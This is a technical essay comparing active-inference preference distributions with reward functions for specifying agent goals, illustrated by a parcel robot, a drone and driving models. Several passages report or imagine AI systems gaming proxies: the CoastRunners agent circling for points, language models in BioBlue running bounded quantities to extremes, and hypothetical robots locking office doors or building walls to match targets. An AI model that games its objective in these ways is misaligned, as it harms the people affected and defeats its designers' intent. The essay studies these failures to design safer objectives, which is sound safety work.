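Storing the goal separately also makes failures easier to diagnose. Millidge and colleagues describe active inference as contaminating an accurate model of the environment with biases towards what the agent values, whereas control as inference keeps its model and its goals apart. If the parcel robot collides too often, its engineers will want to know whether it misjudged the floor or its target gave collisions too much probability. They can check this only if they can find an unbiased forecast in the system. The parcel robot has one, because its forecast and its target are two distributions that the score compares. In formulations that merge them, the engineers would first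 have to separate the two.

Conditioning on success can also cause problems. The probability of success is 0.953 for the fast plan and 0.822 for the cautious one, so an agent that simply infers its plan from success prefers the fast plan. It would do so however bad collisions were. Even if a collision could never count as a success, the fast plan's probability of success would still round to 0.953, because collisions happen on only 2 percent of trips and can't reduce it by more than that. This is another case of optimistic inference. According to Millidge and colleagues, the usual remedy is to require the agent's beliefs about the world to follow its model of the dynamics, so that it can influence events only by acting. The agent then maximises expected reward, and worse collisions count for more.

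### Whether the agent should match p*

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, doubt that a desired distribution is a good way to state preferences. If designers want one particular outcome, the agent can assume that it has occurred and infer the action that led to it. The natural extension to a distribution is to draw an outcome from p* and infer the action that would lead to it. But the draw depends only on how desirable each outcome is, not on whether the agent can achieve it. On one trip in a thousand, the parcel robot would draw "collision" as its goal and then choose the fast plan with a probability of 95 percent, because that plan is more likely to cause a collision.

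Active inference avoids this by combining the desired distribution with the agent's model, but Gottwald and Braun argue that no first principle determines how to combine them. Most of the papers they review build expected free energy into the plan probabilities. Another proposal multiplies the model by the desired distribution directly, and they show that this is control as inference with ln p* as the reward. Since control as inference doesn't require a desired distribution, they ask "whether formulating preferences by assuming a desired distribution is well-advised".

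Their disagreement with active inference turns on whether the agent should reproduce p*, or whether it is enough to make highly preferred outcomes likely. The robot's two plans show how much depends on this, since p* and the forecasts are the same in every row of this table:

| How the agent uses p* | Fast plan | Cautious plan | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match it (risk, lower is better) | 0.075 | 0.045 | cautious |
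| Maximise its logarithm (cost, lower is better) | 0.308 | 0.551 | fast |
| Condition on success (probability of success) | 0.953 | 0.822 | fast |
| Draw a goal from it (probability of choosing the plan) | 0.502 | 0.498 | fast, barely |

A designer who writes down p* and nothing else has not yet specified what the robot will do.

Matching can also penalize a perfect record. Suppose a third plan delivers every parcel on time and never collides. Its risk is −ln 0.9, or 0.105 nats, which is worse than either of the other plans. The robot would prefer collisions on 2 percent of its trips to a perfect record because the designers specified that 10 percent of trips should go wrong. Gottwald and Braun describe another odd result, caused by the ambiguity term. Even when two actions lead to exactly the same forecast of observations, the agent's preference between them can reverse depending on how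 much of the randomness comes from the sensors and how much from the world.

Gottwald and Braun themselves suggest the best reply to the objection. The spread in a desired distribution might describe a decision-maker who satisfices, accepting a wide range of outcomes instead of insisting on the best. This fits the biology that active inference came from, because an animal can live with any blood pressure within certain limits. Da Costa and colleagues also cite evidence that people in experiments explore and keep their options open when they could simply collect the most reward.

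The reply supports a goal that tolerates a range of outcomes, but matching requires the agent to produce that range. A satisficing robot that accepts some late parcels doesn't need any to be late, and an animal doesn't need to visit every blood pressure it could survive. The accurate way to write such a goal is as a limit, for example that at most one trip in ten may end late or worse. The evidence about people bears on whether active inference describes them well, not on how an engineer should specify a machine's goal. Matching is right when designers want the variety itself, as when they program a robot guard to patrol unpredictably.

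### What distributions can express and rewards cannot

Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, cannot express some goals. If preference distributions could express these goals, they would have an advantage over rewards even where the conversion between the two is exact.

Some of these goals depend on history. A robot may need to recharge before its third delivery, but the current state may not record how many deliveries it has made. A preference distribution over whole sequences of states could favour the sequences that get the order right. The distribution that Da Costa and colleagues use could not, because it multiplies together a separate preference for each step and so, like a Markovian reward, cannot take history into account. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) discusses reward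 machines, which add a small record of the agent's progress to the state. A reward that depended on history then depends only on the enlarged state, so distributions have no lasting advantage over rewards for these goals.

The other group concerns how often things happen. Suppose the parcel robot tosses a coin before each trip and takes the fast plan on heads and the cautious plan on tails. Its forecast is halfway between the two plans' forecasts, at 0.875 for "delivered", 0.1145 for "late" and 0.0105 for "collision". The risk of this forecast is 0.017 nats, which is better than either plan's. No reward function over the three outcomes can reproduce that ranking, because the expected reward of the coin toss is the average of the two plans' expected rewards and so can't be higher than both.

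Matching a distribution therefore expresses something that no reward on outcomes can, which here is a preference about the mixture. But the mixture can be worse on the outcome that matters most. The coin-tossing robot collides on about 1 percent of its trips, which is ten times both the cautious robot's rate and the rate its target specifies.

Standard expected free energy can fail to capture even a goal about frequency. Suppose designers want a security robot to spend equal time on each of four floors, so they set p* to 0.25 for each. If this p* is treated as a reward, every floor is equally good, and the robot loses nothing by staying on the ground floor all night. Standard expected free energy has the same problem because it compares p* with the forecast for each moment separately. A robot that follows a fixed round knows where it will be at each moment, so it scores ln 4, or 1.39 nats,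 at every step, the same as a robot that never leaves the ground floor. Sajid and colleagues mention state marginal matching, a reinforcement learning method that compares a target with the share of time the agent spends in each state, which would favour the round. A reward function with memory would also favour it, for example by rewarding the robot for entering a floor it had not visited since its last round.

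Rosas and colleagues give the most recent general account of how the two notations relate. They split a decision problem into the probability of each course of events, the return it earns, and the rule for combining returns when the agent is uncertain. When that rule is an ordinary average, each course of events contributes its return multiplied by its probability, so a modeller can shift part of one factor into the other without changing the product.

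Suppose the robot earns 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.95 for the fast plan and 0.80 for the cautious one. If we double the weight of "delivered" in each forecast, rescale each forecast so that its probabilities add up to 1, and halve the reward for a delivery, the fast plan's probability of delivering on time rises to 0.974 and the cautious plan's to 0.889. Their expected rewards become 0.487 and 0.444, so the fast plan still ranks first. Rosas and colleagues prove that a family of such changes always preserves the ranking. Someone who saw only the robot's choices could not tell whether it was realistic and valued deliveries highly, or was optimistic and valued them less.

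The same freedom lets a modeller rewrite a return as a log probability, as active inference does. According to Rosas and colleagues, prior preferences then encode the original return up to a positive scale factor and a constant that doesn't depend on the plan. They call their framework neutral between active inference and standard reinforcement learning, and leave aside active inference's broader claims about living things.

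Their third ingredient, the rule for combining returns, gives designers another way to get a cautious robot. One such rule, conditional value at risk, averages only the worst outcomes, up to some fraction of the total. If the designers set the fraction at 2 percent and use the rewards from the first table, the fast plan scores −6.80, because its worst 2 percent of trips are all collisions. The cautious plan scores −2.44, because most of its worst trips are only late. The robot therefore drives slowly, without anyone having to specify how often it should be late. The cautious plan would also have the higher ordinary expected reward if the designers set the penalty for a collision at 20 instead of 6.80.

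The well-known failures of reward functions don't seem to come from this limit on what rewards can express. A Markovian reward for finishing the boat race ahead of the others would have been easy to write if the state included the boats' positions. OpenAI used the game's score because the game already provided it and it seemed close enough to that goal.

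## Whether matching a target prevents extreme optimisation

The CoastRunners score was a reasonable guide to good racing while players earned points in the usual way, but it stopped being one when an agent maximised it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they usually write down a proxy. The best safety argument for preference distributions is that an agent does less damage by matching a bad proxy than by maximising it.

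A reward maximiser always prefers more of its proxy, whereas a matching agent has a target it can reach. Once its forecast equals p*, its risk is at its minimum of zero. Suppose OpenAI had given the boat a preference distribution over scores, a bell curve centred on the average human score with a standard deviation of 10 percent of that average (an invented figure). The circling agent typically scored 20 percent above the human average, which would be 2 nats more surprising than the average score under this distribution. A matching agent would therefore treat the extra points as an error.

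Pihlakas (2024), in *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, argues similarly for bounded goals of any kind. Too much food or water is harmful, as is too little, so an agent that models such needs correctly has a point at which to stop. He argues that such a limit lowers the stakes of optimisation, gives agents less reason for extreme actions and arguably weakens Goodhart's law.

The argument assumes that the target is bounded, that the agent is scored on how well it matches the target, and that the target is right. A bound alone does little to prevent extreme optimisation. The reward ln p* is also bounded, since for the parcel robot it can never exceed ln 0.9, or −0.105. But a maximiser reaches that value only if on-time delivery is certain, so it keeps pushing the probability towards 1. A matching agent scores best when its forecast has some spread. This difference disappears as precision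 grows without limit, and the matching agent becomes a maximiser.

### A nearly perfect plan

Suppose the parcel robot's engineers fit better brakes and find a dry route. The robot now has a third plan, with forecast probabilities of 0.998 for "delivered", 0.001 for "late" and 0.001 for "collision". This plan is better than the fast plan on every outcome. It is also no more likely to end in a collision than the cautious plan, and is almost never late.

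The best plan's risk is 0.998 × ln(0.998/0.90) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.099) + 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.001), which comes to 0.1032 − 0.0046 + 0, or about 0.099 nats. This is higher than the fast plan's 0.075 and the cautious plan's 0.045, so the robot ranks the best plan last. The robot penalises it, as it does a perfect record, because fewer parcels are late than the target specifies.

The robot could even combine the new plan with being late on purpose. Suppose it can also wait in the lobby until the parcel is overdue, which gives a forecast of 0 for "delivered", 0.999 for "late" and 0.001 for "collision". If it chooses at random before each trip, waiting in the lobby 9.8 percent of the time and otherwise following the new plan, its overall forecast is exactly 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001. Its risk is then zero, the lowest possible value.

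One reply is that the designers wrote the wrong target, since nobody wants a tenth of the parcels to be late. They can raise the precision β from 1 to 2, which gives the sharper target worked out earlier, with a probability of 0.988 for "delivered".

| Plan | Risk with β = 1 | Risk with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly perfect | 0.099 | 0.014 |
| Fast | 0.075 | 0.184 |
| Cautious | 0.045 | 0.397 |

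At a β of 1.11 the robot still ranks the cautious plan first and the nearly perfect one last, but at 1.13 the whole order is reversed. Between those values, the preferred probability of an on-time delivery rises only from 0.920 to 0.923. Designers who picked 0.90 because it is a round number probably did not know how close they were to the opposite ranking.

The sharper target ranks the plans sensibly, but it removes most of the protection against extreme optimisation. The risk of a perfect delivery record falls from 0.105 nats under the original target to 0.012 nats under the sharper one. That is lower than the nearly perfect plan's 0.014 nats, so the robot will now try to get from nearly perfect to perfect, as a maximiser would. The spread in the target discourages the robot from seeking certainty, but it also makes the robot turn down good plans.

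### Acceptable frequency and strength of desire

Each probability in p* has to represent both how often an outcome may happen and how much the designers want it, although people would normally give different answers to those two questions. A courier company might expect 90 percent of its parcels to arrive on time and still want every one to.

A reward maximiser's ranking of plans depends only on the relative sizes of its rewards, so doubling all the robot's rewards leaves the ranking unchanged. For a matching agent, doubling the log preferences is the same as doubling β, which reversed the ranking.

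The two readings also appear in how researchers describe β. Da Costa and colleagues say that it measures how motivated the agent is to occupy the most rewarding states, so it is a strength of desire. Gottwald and Braun derive the same exponential formula from a statement about averages. Suppose someone throws a die many times and reports only that the average was 2. Many distributions over the six faces have that average, and the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that the largest number of possible sequences of throws would produce. In this distribution, a face's probability falls exponentially with its number of dots, and β is the value that makes the average 2.

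The same calculation converts β into an average penalty for the parcel robot. With the earlier rewards of 0, −2.21 and −6.80, a β of 1 corresponds to an average penalty of 0.225 per trip, and a β of 2 to an average of 0.026. Designers who doubled β to make the robot twice as keen would therefore be specifying an average penalty more than eight times smaller.

The designers can't solve this by copying the best achievable frequencies into the target. Suppose they set p* to the nearly perfect plan's forecast of 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. That plan now has zero risk. But lateness and collisions now have the same preferred probability, because the plan makes them equally rare, so the robot treats a late parcel as being exactly as bad as a crash. If the dry route is closed one day and only the two older plans remain, the fast plan has a risk of 0.12 nats and the cautious plan 0.88. The robot therefore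 chooses the fast plan, which causes 20 times as many collisions as the cautious one.

### Extreme means to a moderate end

Even if p* gives exactly the rates of delivery, lateness and collision that the designers want, a robot can match it in ways they would hate. If the robot can control the building's doors, it might lock people in their offices whenever it passes and adjust its speed in the empty corridors until the forecast matches the target. This plan has zero risk because p* covers only those three outcomes, not whether people are locked in.

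The boat has the same problem. A target centred on the average human score discourages it from circling in the lagoon indefinitely, but it could still circle until it reached an ordinary score and then stop, without finishing the race. Matching the target limits how many points the agent tries to collect, but doesn't make points a better proxy for progress in the race.

A reachable goal can also leave room for ever more certainty. Imagine a robot that guards a parcel in a locker, with a preferred probability of 0.999999 that the parcel is still there in the morning. A locked door gives it a 99 percent chance, a camera as well raises this to 99.9 percent, and a concrete wall raises it to 99.99 percent. The risks are 0.082, 0.0059 and 0.00036 nats. The wall is worth less than a tenth as much as the camera, but if nothing else counts against it, a robot that takes the best plan will build it.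 (A robot that draws its plan from the softmax hardly distinguishes between the three, and so builds the wall about a third of the time.)

With a target of 0.9 instead, even the locked door would provide more security than the robot was told to expect, and the concrete would be even further from the target. A broad target therefore removes the incentive to pursue ever greater certainty in order to reduce risk. But expected free energy also rewards gaining information, which can give an agent reasons to keep acting after its risk has reached zero.

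The more direct remedy for the concrete wall is to include effort, expense and disruption in the agent's goal. Designers could add them to the outcomes in p*, or subtract them from a reward. Either way, they have to think of them first, which has always been a difficulty with reward functions.

### Satisficing and quantilizers

Researchers had proposed ways to build less extreme agents without using preference distributions. One is satisficing, a term the economist Herbert Simon introduced in the 1950s. A satisficing parcel robot might accept any plan that delivers on time at least 90 percent of the time. The fast plan and the nearly perfect one both pass, and the cautious one fails.

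But the threshold doesn't determine which acceptable plan the robot chooses. Locking the office doors also meets the threshold, as does writing a program that maximises deliveries and letting it run the building, which might be an easy way to succeed. A satisficer has no reason to seek out or avoid such plans, so its safety depends on the order in which it happens to consider its options.

Quantilizers, which the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limit extreme optimisation by restricting how the agent chooses plans. The designers start from a base distribution over plans that they consider fairly safe, such as the routes that human couriers take. The quantilizer ranks these plans by expected reward and draws one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10 percent as measured by the base distribution. With that fraction, no plan can be more than ten times as likely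 as it was among the couriers. If couriers would lock the office doors on one trip in a million, the robot does so on at most one trip in 100,000.

This guarantees a limit on expected harm, even if the designers don't know what might go wrong. For any harm measured as a non-negative number, the expected amount is at most ten times the couriers' own. The limit is higher if the couriers themselves cause more harm, and it rises as the designers make the fraction smaller to get better performance. It applies to each draw separately, so small risks add up over many trips.

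Unlike p*, which describes how the job should turn out, a quantilizer is anchored to how people do the job. Gottwald and Braun describe a softer anchor, which minimises the average cost plus 1/β times the KL divergence from a reference distribution. The solution multiplies each reference probability by e^(−β × cost), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference distribution covers plans, this keeps the agent near familiar plans when their costs are similar. But it doesn't cap how much more probable a plan can become. Suppose β is 1 and the robot wrongly estimates that a bizarre plan costs 20 units less than all the others. Even if the couriers would choose that plan only once in a million trips, its new probability is 99.8 percent. The quantilizer would keep it at one in 100,000 or less.

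### Set points

Homeostatic objectives are closer to active inference because they come from the same biology. They give the agent a set point and penalise distance from it in both directions. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, a study of agents that share one another's bodily needs, explains how reinforcement learning can do this. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) defines the drive D as a quantity such as the distance between the body's current state and its set point, and pays a reward whenever the drive falls:

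reward = k × (drive before − drive after)

Here k is a positive constant. If a robot's battery has a set point of 80 percent, charging it from 60 to 70 earns 10k, and overcharging it from 80 to 90 loses 10k. The rewards over a day add up to k times the drop in drive from start to finish, so the total can't exceed k times the starting drive. An agent can't collect points by going round in circles, as the boat did, because it loses as much when it leaves the set point as it gains when it returns. If later rewards count for less, as is usual in reinforcement learning, such a loop makes a small loss.

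This is an ordinary reward, like the earlier one that peaks at 37°C. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats the goal as a standard case of expected utility, where utility is the negative of the distance from the set point raised to some power, and the agent maximises its average. Boundedness alone is therefore not a reason to prefer active inference.

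The two approaches do differ in how they treat variation. A set-point agent whose cost is squared distance does best by staying exactly on the set point, while a matching agent also tries to reproduce the target's spread. Take the earlier bell curve for body temperature, centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of half a degree. A medical device that matched this curve would have zero risk if it let the patient's temperature vary by the same half degree. Its risk would be 1.13 nats if it held the standard deviation to 0.1 degrees, but only 0.81 nats if it let the standard deviation grow to a full degree, so it would score better for looser control. Da Costa and colleagues illustrate matching with a forecast whose width is fixed, so actions can change only its centre. The best action is then to move the centre onto the target, and the agent is never penalised for being too steady.

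Most agents have several needs, and an excess of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. Pihlakas tests this in small grid worlds where an agent has to eat and drink, with penalties for too little and too much of each. One version adds gold, which has no upper limit, to test whether the agent neglects food and water to collect it. How the designers combine the needs affects the result. If they add up plain distances from the targets, being two units short of water is no worse than being one unit short of both food and water. Bell-curve preferences avoid this because surprise grows with the square of the distance. Being two standard deviations off on one need adds 2 nats of surprise, while being one standard deviation off on each of two needs adds 1 nat in total, so the agent has a reason to balance them. A reward that penalises squared distances has the same effect.

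### Language models on set-point tasks

Designers of language-model agents often state goals in plain words, and a bounded goal is easy to state this way. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether models treat such a goal as bounded. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, through simple simulations ten times each, with 100 steps per run. In the set-point tasks, the model had to keep a randomly drifting quantity near 100 by choosing how much to consume at each step. Consumption could only raise the quantity, so when it was too high the model had to wait for it to drift down.

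With one quantity, both models mostly succeeded. With two independent quantities, they were told to keep both within a narrow band, but they often did well for a while and then pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept close to both targets for about 40 steps, then began raising the second quantity, which was 232 above target by step 96. In another, it increased its consumption by five units at a time until it was taking 325 in a single step and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

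The models also did badly at balancing two goals that had no upper limit but gave diminishing returns. Claude 3.5 Haiku ended one run with a total of 1,076 for the first goal and 154 for the second, and it added nothing to the second in the last 90 steps. A hint about the need for balance improved performance, but some runs still failed in this way.

These results count against the idea that an agent will avoid extremes because its stated goal has a limit. They are much weaker evidence of how often agents go to extremes, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose found the failures by reading the logs, chose examples to illustrate them and reported no overall failure rates. Much newer models may behave differently. Neither of the models tested was calculating a divergence from a target distribution, so the tests don't show that an active inference agent would fail in the same way.

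The cause is also uncertain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on assuming that more is better, or may copy the pattern of their own recent actions. The run that rose in steps of five fits the second explanation well, since a model trained to continue text could have been continuing a number sequence. If so, the limit on the goal had no effect because the goal was no longer determining what the model did.

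A model can also keep the right goal and still choose the wrong action. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) tested several language models as controllers of a heater and a fan. In one case the enclosure was at 25 degrees, and both the set point and the outside air were at 20. Mistral-7B and Qwen-3 14B turned on the fan. GPT-4o left both devices off, with the explanation that the enclosure would cool by itself and that fan use should be kept to a minimum. Phi-4 Mini turned the heater to full power "to reduce temperature". Its output had the right goal but the wrong effect for the heater, so a better-specified target would not have helped.

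Pihlakas and Kuriakose's models saw both rewards and the quantities they were supposed to control. The researchers leave open whether the models would behave differently if they saw only the quantities. Running the same tasks with and without visible rewards would help show how much of the runaway behaviour comes from seeing rewards.

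## Writing a safety constraint as an improbable outcome

Designers want to keep some outcomes very rare or rule them out. In active inference, the basic method is to give such an outcome a very low preferred probability, so that any plan likely to cause it scores badly. The parcel robot's preferred probability for a collision, for example, is 0.001. Such a constraint protects people less than it seems to. The score uses the logarithm of the probability, so making the probability many times smaller worsens the score only modestly.

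### The price of a collision

A collision's log preference is 6.80 nats below that of an on-time delivery, and a late parcel's is 2.21 nats below, so the robot treats a collision as only 3.1 times as bad as a late parcel.

Suppose the designers decide that a collision should be 1,000 times as bad. It then has to cost 2,207 nats. If they leave the other two outcomes as they are, each extra multiple of badness multiplies the preferred probability of a collision by another 0.11, which is 0.099 divided by 0.90:

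| How bad a collision is, compared with a late parcel | Preferred probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| 3.1 times | 0.001 |
| 10 times | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 100 times | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁵⁹ |

People have no intuition for the difference between 10⁻⁹⁶ and 10⁻⁹⁵⁹. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can't represent a positive value below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, so a program that stored ordinary probabilities would round the probability assigned to a collision to zero if a collision were more than about 337 times as bad as a late parcel. Engineers can store the logarithm instead, but then they are choosing a penalty of about 2,207, just as they would for a reward function.

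Raising the precision β doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies both penalties by the same number. The designers could instead reduce the penalty for lateness. With preferred probabilities of 0.5014 for "delivered", 0.4980 for "late" and 0.0006 for "collision", a collision is again 1,000 times as bad as a late parcel, and none of the probabilities is extremely small. This works for an agent that maximises expected log preference, but an agent that matches the distribution would try to be late half the time. Its risk would be 0.68 nats for the nearly perfect plan and 0.19 for the cautious one.

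Designers can also set a maximiser's penalty for collisions too high. If only the fast and cautious plans are available, the robot switches to the cautious one when a collision counts as about 8.9 times as bad as a late parcel, which requires a preferred collision probability of about three in a billion. A third option is to stay parked, which makes every parcel late but never causes a collision. Under the cautious plan, the robot still collides on one trip in a thousand and is late on 19.9 percent of trips. It therefore prefers to stay parked once a collision counts as more than 801 times as bad as a late parcel, so designers who chose 1,000 as a round number would get a robot that stays parked.

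How strongly an agent avoids an outcome also depends on what it could get instead. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, tested an agent in a grid world with two goals, only one of which gave a reward. A cue at the end of a dead-end corridor showed which one. The agent's preferred probabilities were 0.998 for seeing a reward, 0.001 for seeing a loss and 0.001 for seeing neither.

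These preferences give a loss and seeing neither a reward nor a loss the same penalty of 6.9 nats. Going to a goal at random has an average penalty of about 3.5 nats per step, so the agent does better by guessing than by waiting. Finding out which goal has the reward is worth at most 0.69 nats at any one step, too little to make up for the delay. A standard active inference agent never visited the cue and reached the right goal in 45 percent of 200 trials. When Kouw changed the log preferences to make a loss worse than waiting, the agent visited the cue every time and failed only once.

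Matching the target can also lead the robot to choose a plan with more collisions. Suppose the corridors are so busy that the robot can deliver only 80 percent of its parcels on time. Under the cautious plan, 19.9 percent of deliveries are late and 0.1 percent end in a collision, for a risk of 0.0447 nats. A plan with 19.8 percent late and 0.2 percent collisions has a slightly lower risk, 0.0444 nats, because it keeps lateness and collisions in the target's proportion of 99 to 1, so the robot chooses it even though it doubles the collision rate. A low preferred probability therefore doesn't work as a limit, even for an agent that tries to reproduce its target.

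### Outcomes with zero probability

If designers specify that the robot must never collide with anything by setting the preferred probability of a collision to exactly zero, the robot can't distinguish the fast plan from one that collides once in a trillion trips. Because −ln 0 is infinite, both plans get an infinite score, as they do with an infinitely sharp target. The softmax can't separate them either, because it gives each plan a weight of zero, and normalizing those weights means dividing zero by zero.

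If some plan, such as staying parked, has no chance of a collision, the robot will always choose it. In many models, though, even staying parked has some chance of a collision, because a bell curve over the robot's future position gives some probability to every point in the corridor, including where people are standing.

Giving collisions a very small positive probability avoids this breakdown. As that probability shrinks, collisions dominate the score, and the robot ranks its plans by how likely they are to cause one. It considers lateness only when two plans are almost equally safe. This ranking is closer to what designers usually mean by "never", but the robot still favours staying parked.

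Agents often estimate a forecast by simulating a limited number of possible futures, so an infinite penalty can appear or disappear by chance. *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023) models human driving with preferences for speed, gentle acceleration, lane position and the absence of conflicts with pedestrians. It describes the last as an absolute preference for "no-conflict", which, taken literally, gives a conflict zero probability. The model represents possible futures with 75 samples. If the parcel robot also used 75 samples, it would see no collisions in about 22 percent of its evaluations of the fast plan, and would then score the plan as if collisions were impossible.

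The driving model also shows what happens when the forecast is wrong. The simulated car approached a parked vehicle that might be hiding a pedestrian. When the model assigned a 20 percent probability to a pedestrian being there, the car slowed down until it could see past the obstacle. Engström and colleagues then set that probability to zero in the model while assuming the true chance was still 20 percent. The car drove past at close to the speed limit. The model's absolute preference against a conflict made no difference because the model did not predict one.

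### Hand-set prices in practice

A later driving model, described in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), uses finite penalties. It assigns a log preference of −10,000 to a collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second, −15,000 to leaving the road, and −1,000 to driving on a lane boundary or in an opposing lane. A log preference of −10,000 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴³, which nobody would choose directly.

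The model adds these penalties to those for driving at the wrong speed, braking and steering, so it can trade one off against another. Its preference for acceleration is a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared. Under that curve, braking at 5 metres per second squared adds a penalty of 1,250 nats for each 0.2-second step, more than straddling a lane boundary does. Schumann and colleagues report that the model generally brakes to avoid a collision at low speeds and swerves at high speeds, where braking would incur a larger penalty.

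The researchers tuned these penalties by hand, along with ten other parameters, usually trying only three or four values for each. They wanted the model to behave like human drivers, who sometimes crash, so the penalties were not meant as a safety specification. Still, the model's behavior shows that a large penalty does not prevent crashes on its own. In a simulated intersection where another car fails to give way, the model often crashed in the more critical of two versions, despite a penalty of 10,000 nats.

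Schumann and colleagues then removed the model's expectation that other drivers follow the rules, leaving its preferences unchanged. The model avoided a collision in nearly every run because it accounted for the danger sooner. In another scenario, where an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane, letting the model consider more plans cut its collision rate by between a third and a half. These changes affected how the model predicted or searched, but not the penalty for a collision.

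Some robot controllers express a constraint as a force. The controller in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025) moves a robot towards its goal and adds a push away from obstacles and joint limits. The push from a joint limit is zero until the joint comes within a chosen distance γ of it. Within that distance, the push has strength k × (1/d − 1/γ), where d is the remaining distance and k is a constant. If k is 1 and γ is 0.1 radians, the push is 10 at 0.05 radians from the limit and 90 at 0.01 radians.

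Unlike the push from a fixed log preference, this push grows without bound as the joint approaches its limit. A stronger pull from the goal therefore moves the joint closer to the limit without making the limit itself attractive. But designers still have to choose k and γ, and obstacle avoidance depends on the robot's beliefs about where it and the obstacles are.

### Putting a limit on the forecast

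A safety engineer will often find it easier to require that the chance of a collision stay below 1 percent than to say how many late parcels are as bad as one collision. Control engineers call this requirement a chance constraint, which limits the probability of leaving a safe region. Van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues (2021) point out in *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* that ordinary preferences can't directly express such a constraint, and they add it to active inference as a condition on what the agent predicts.

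The agent first makes its usual forecast and adds up the probability inside the safe region, Φ. The limit, ε, is the largest acceptable probability of being outside. If 1 − Φ is no greater than ε, the forecast stays as it is. Otherwise the agent rescales the two parts separately:

- It multiplies every probability inside the safe region by (1 − ε)/Φ.
- It multiplies every probability outside the region by ε/(1 − Φ).

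The total is still 1, and exactly ε now lies outside the safe region. If the safe region for the parcel robot contains every outcome except a collision, a limit of 1 percent changes the fast plan's forecast as follows:

| Outcome | Original forecast | Multiplied by | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivered | 0.95 | 1.010 | 0.960 |
| late | 0.03 | 1.010 | 0.030 |
| collision | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.010 |

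The ratio of on-time to late deliveries is unchanged, so the designers can limit collisions without specifying how often parcels should be late.

The two factors also imply that a collision is penalized by ln(1.010/0.5), or 0.70 nats, relative to a safe outcome. The penalty would have been 2.40 nats if the original forecast had given collisions a probability of 10 percent, and zero if it had given them less than 1 percent. Designers choose the limit, and the penalty is calculated from that limit and the forecast probability of a collision.

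Predicting fewer collisions makes the corridor safer only if it changes what the robot does. The agent passes the correction back through its model to find actions that would make the corrected forecast true. A robot that can vary its speed might slow down until its forecast met the limit.

For continuous quantities such as height, rescaling leaves a sudden jump at the edge of the safe region, which makes later calculations difficult. Van de Laar and colleagues replace the rescaled distribution with a bell curve with the same mean and variance. Because the bell curve can put some probability back outside the region, they repeat the correction until the excess is negligible.

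They use a quantity called Bethe free energy instead of expected free energy. It makes the calculations easier to divide among the parts of a large model, but it gives the agent no reason to seek information unless designers add one.

### A drone in the wind

Van de Laar and colleagues compared a chance constraint with an ordinary preference distribution, using a simulated drone that had to stay above a height of 1. The drone could observe its height and choose how fast to climb or descend. A vertical wind then moved it by a random amount. The drone had access to the average wind at each moment and the wind's variance of 0.2. In the main comparison, it planned one step ahead.

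One version of the drone had a 1 percent limit on the predicted probability of being below a height of 1. The other had a preference distribution over heights, a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.18478. Van de Laar and colleagues chose this variance so that about 1 percent of the curve lay below 1, which makes the two specifications look equivalent.

In 10,000 simulations, a downdraught pushed the drone towards the boundary for part of each run. The share of constrained drones below the boundary mostly stayed under 1 percent. Among drones with the preference distribution, the share systematically exceeded 1 percent, and the worst violations were larger. These drones also descended whenever they were too far above their preferred height, although nothing required them to be lower. The constrained drones did nothing once they were high enough.

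Van de Laar and colleagues say the excess arises because the preference distribution is only one input to the drone's beliefs, whereas the constraint applies to those beliefs after the drone has combined all its information. The beliefs can therefore put more than 1 percent probability below the boundary even though the preference distribution does not.

If acting carries almost no penalty, the goal-driven drone moves until its forecast is centred on its preferred height of 2. The wind gives that forecast a variance of 0.2, slightly more than the preferred 0.18478, so about 1.27 percent of the forecast lies below 1. To reduce that to exactly 1 percent, the drone would have to aim for a height of about 2.04.

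Designers could raise the preferred height to 2.04, but they would have to change it again for different weather. If the wind's variance doubled to 0.4, a drone that still aimed for 2 would have a 5.7 percent chance of ending the step below the boundary. A constrained drone whose model included the change would aim for about 2.47 without anyone adjusting its goal.

The unnecessary descents can make the drone less safe. In calm conditions, a drone at a height of 3 that does nothing has about a 0.0004 percent chance of ending the next step below 1. The goal-driven drone descends to 2, which raises the chance to 1.27 percent. It descends because its designers described safety as a typical height, when they cared only about a minimum.

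The constrained drone depends on its forecast as heavily as the parcel robot does. If the true standard deviation of the wind were twice the value in the drone's model, aiming for 2.04 would put the drone below the boundary about 12 percent of the time, instead of the predicted 1 percent. The constraint can't reveal this error because it applies only to the predictions.

Adding other preferences to the model can also weaken the constraint in practice, even if the 1 percent in the specification stays the same. When van de Laar and colleagues added a strong preference for small control inputs, the drone corrected its height more gradually and spent longer violating the limit. They present this as a useful trade-off between smooth control and keeping to the limit.

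The limit also applies to each moment separately. If violations at different steps were independent, a drone with a 1 percent chance of a violation at each step would have a 63 percent chance of at least one in 100 steps. All violations count equally, whether the drone dips just below the boundary or hits the ground. Designers who want to distinguish between them need to add a second limit or a penalty that increases with severity.

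### Calculating the price from the limit

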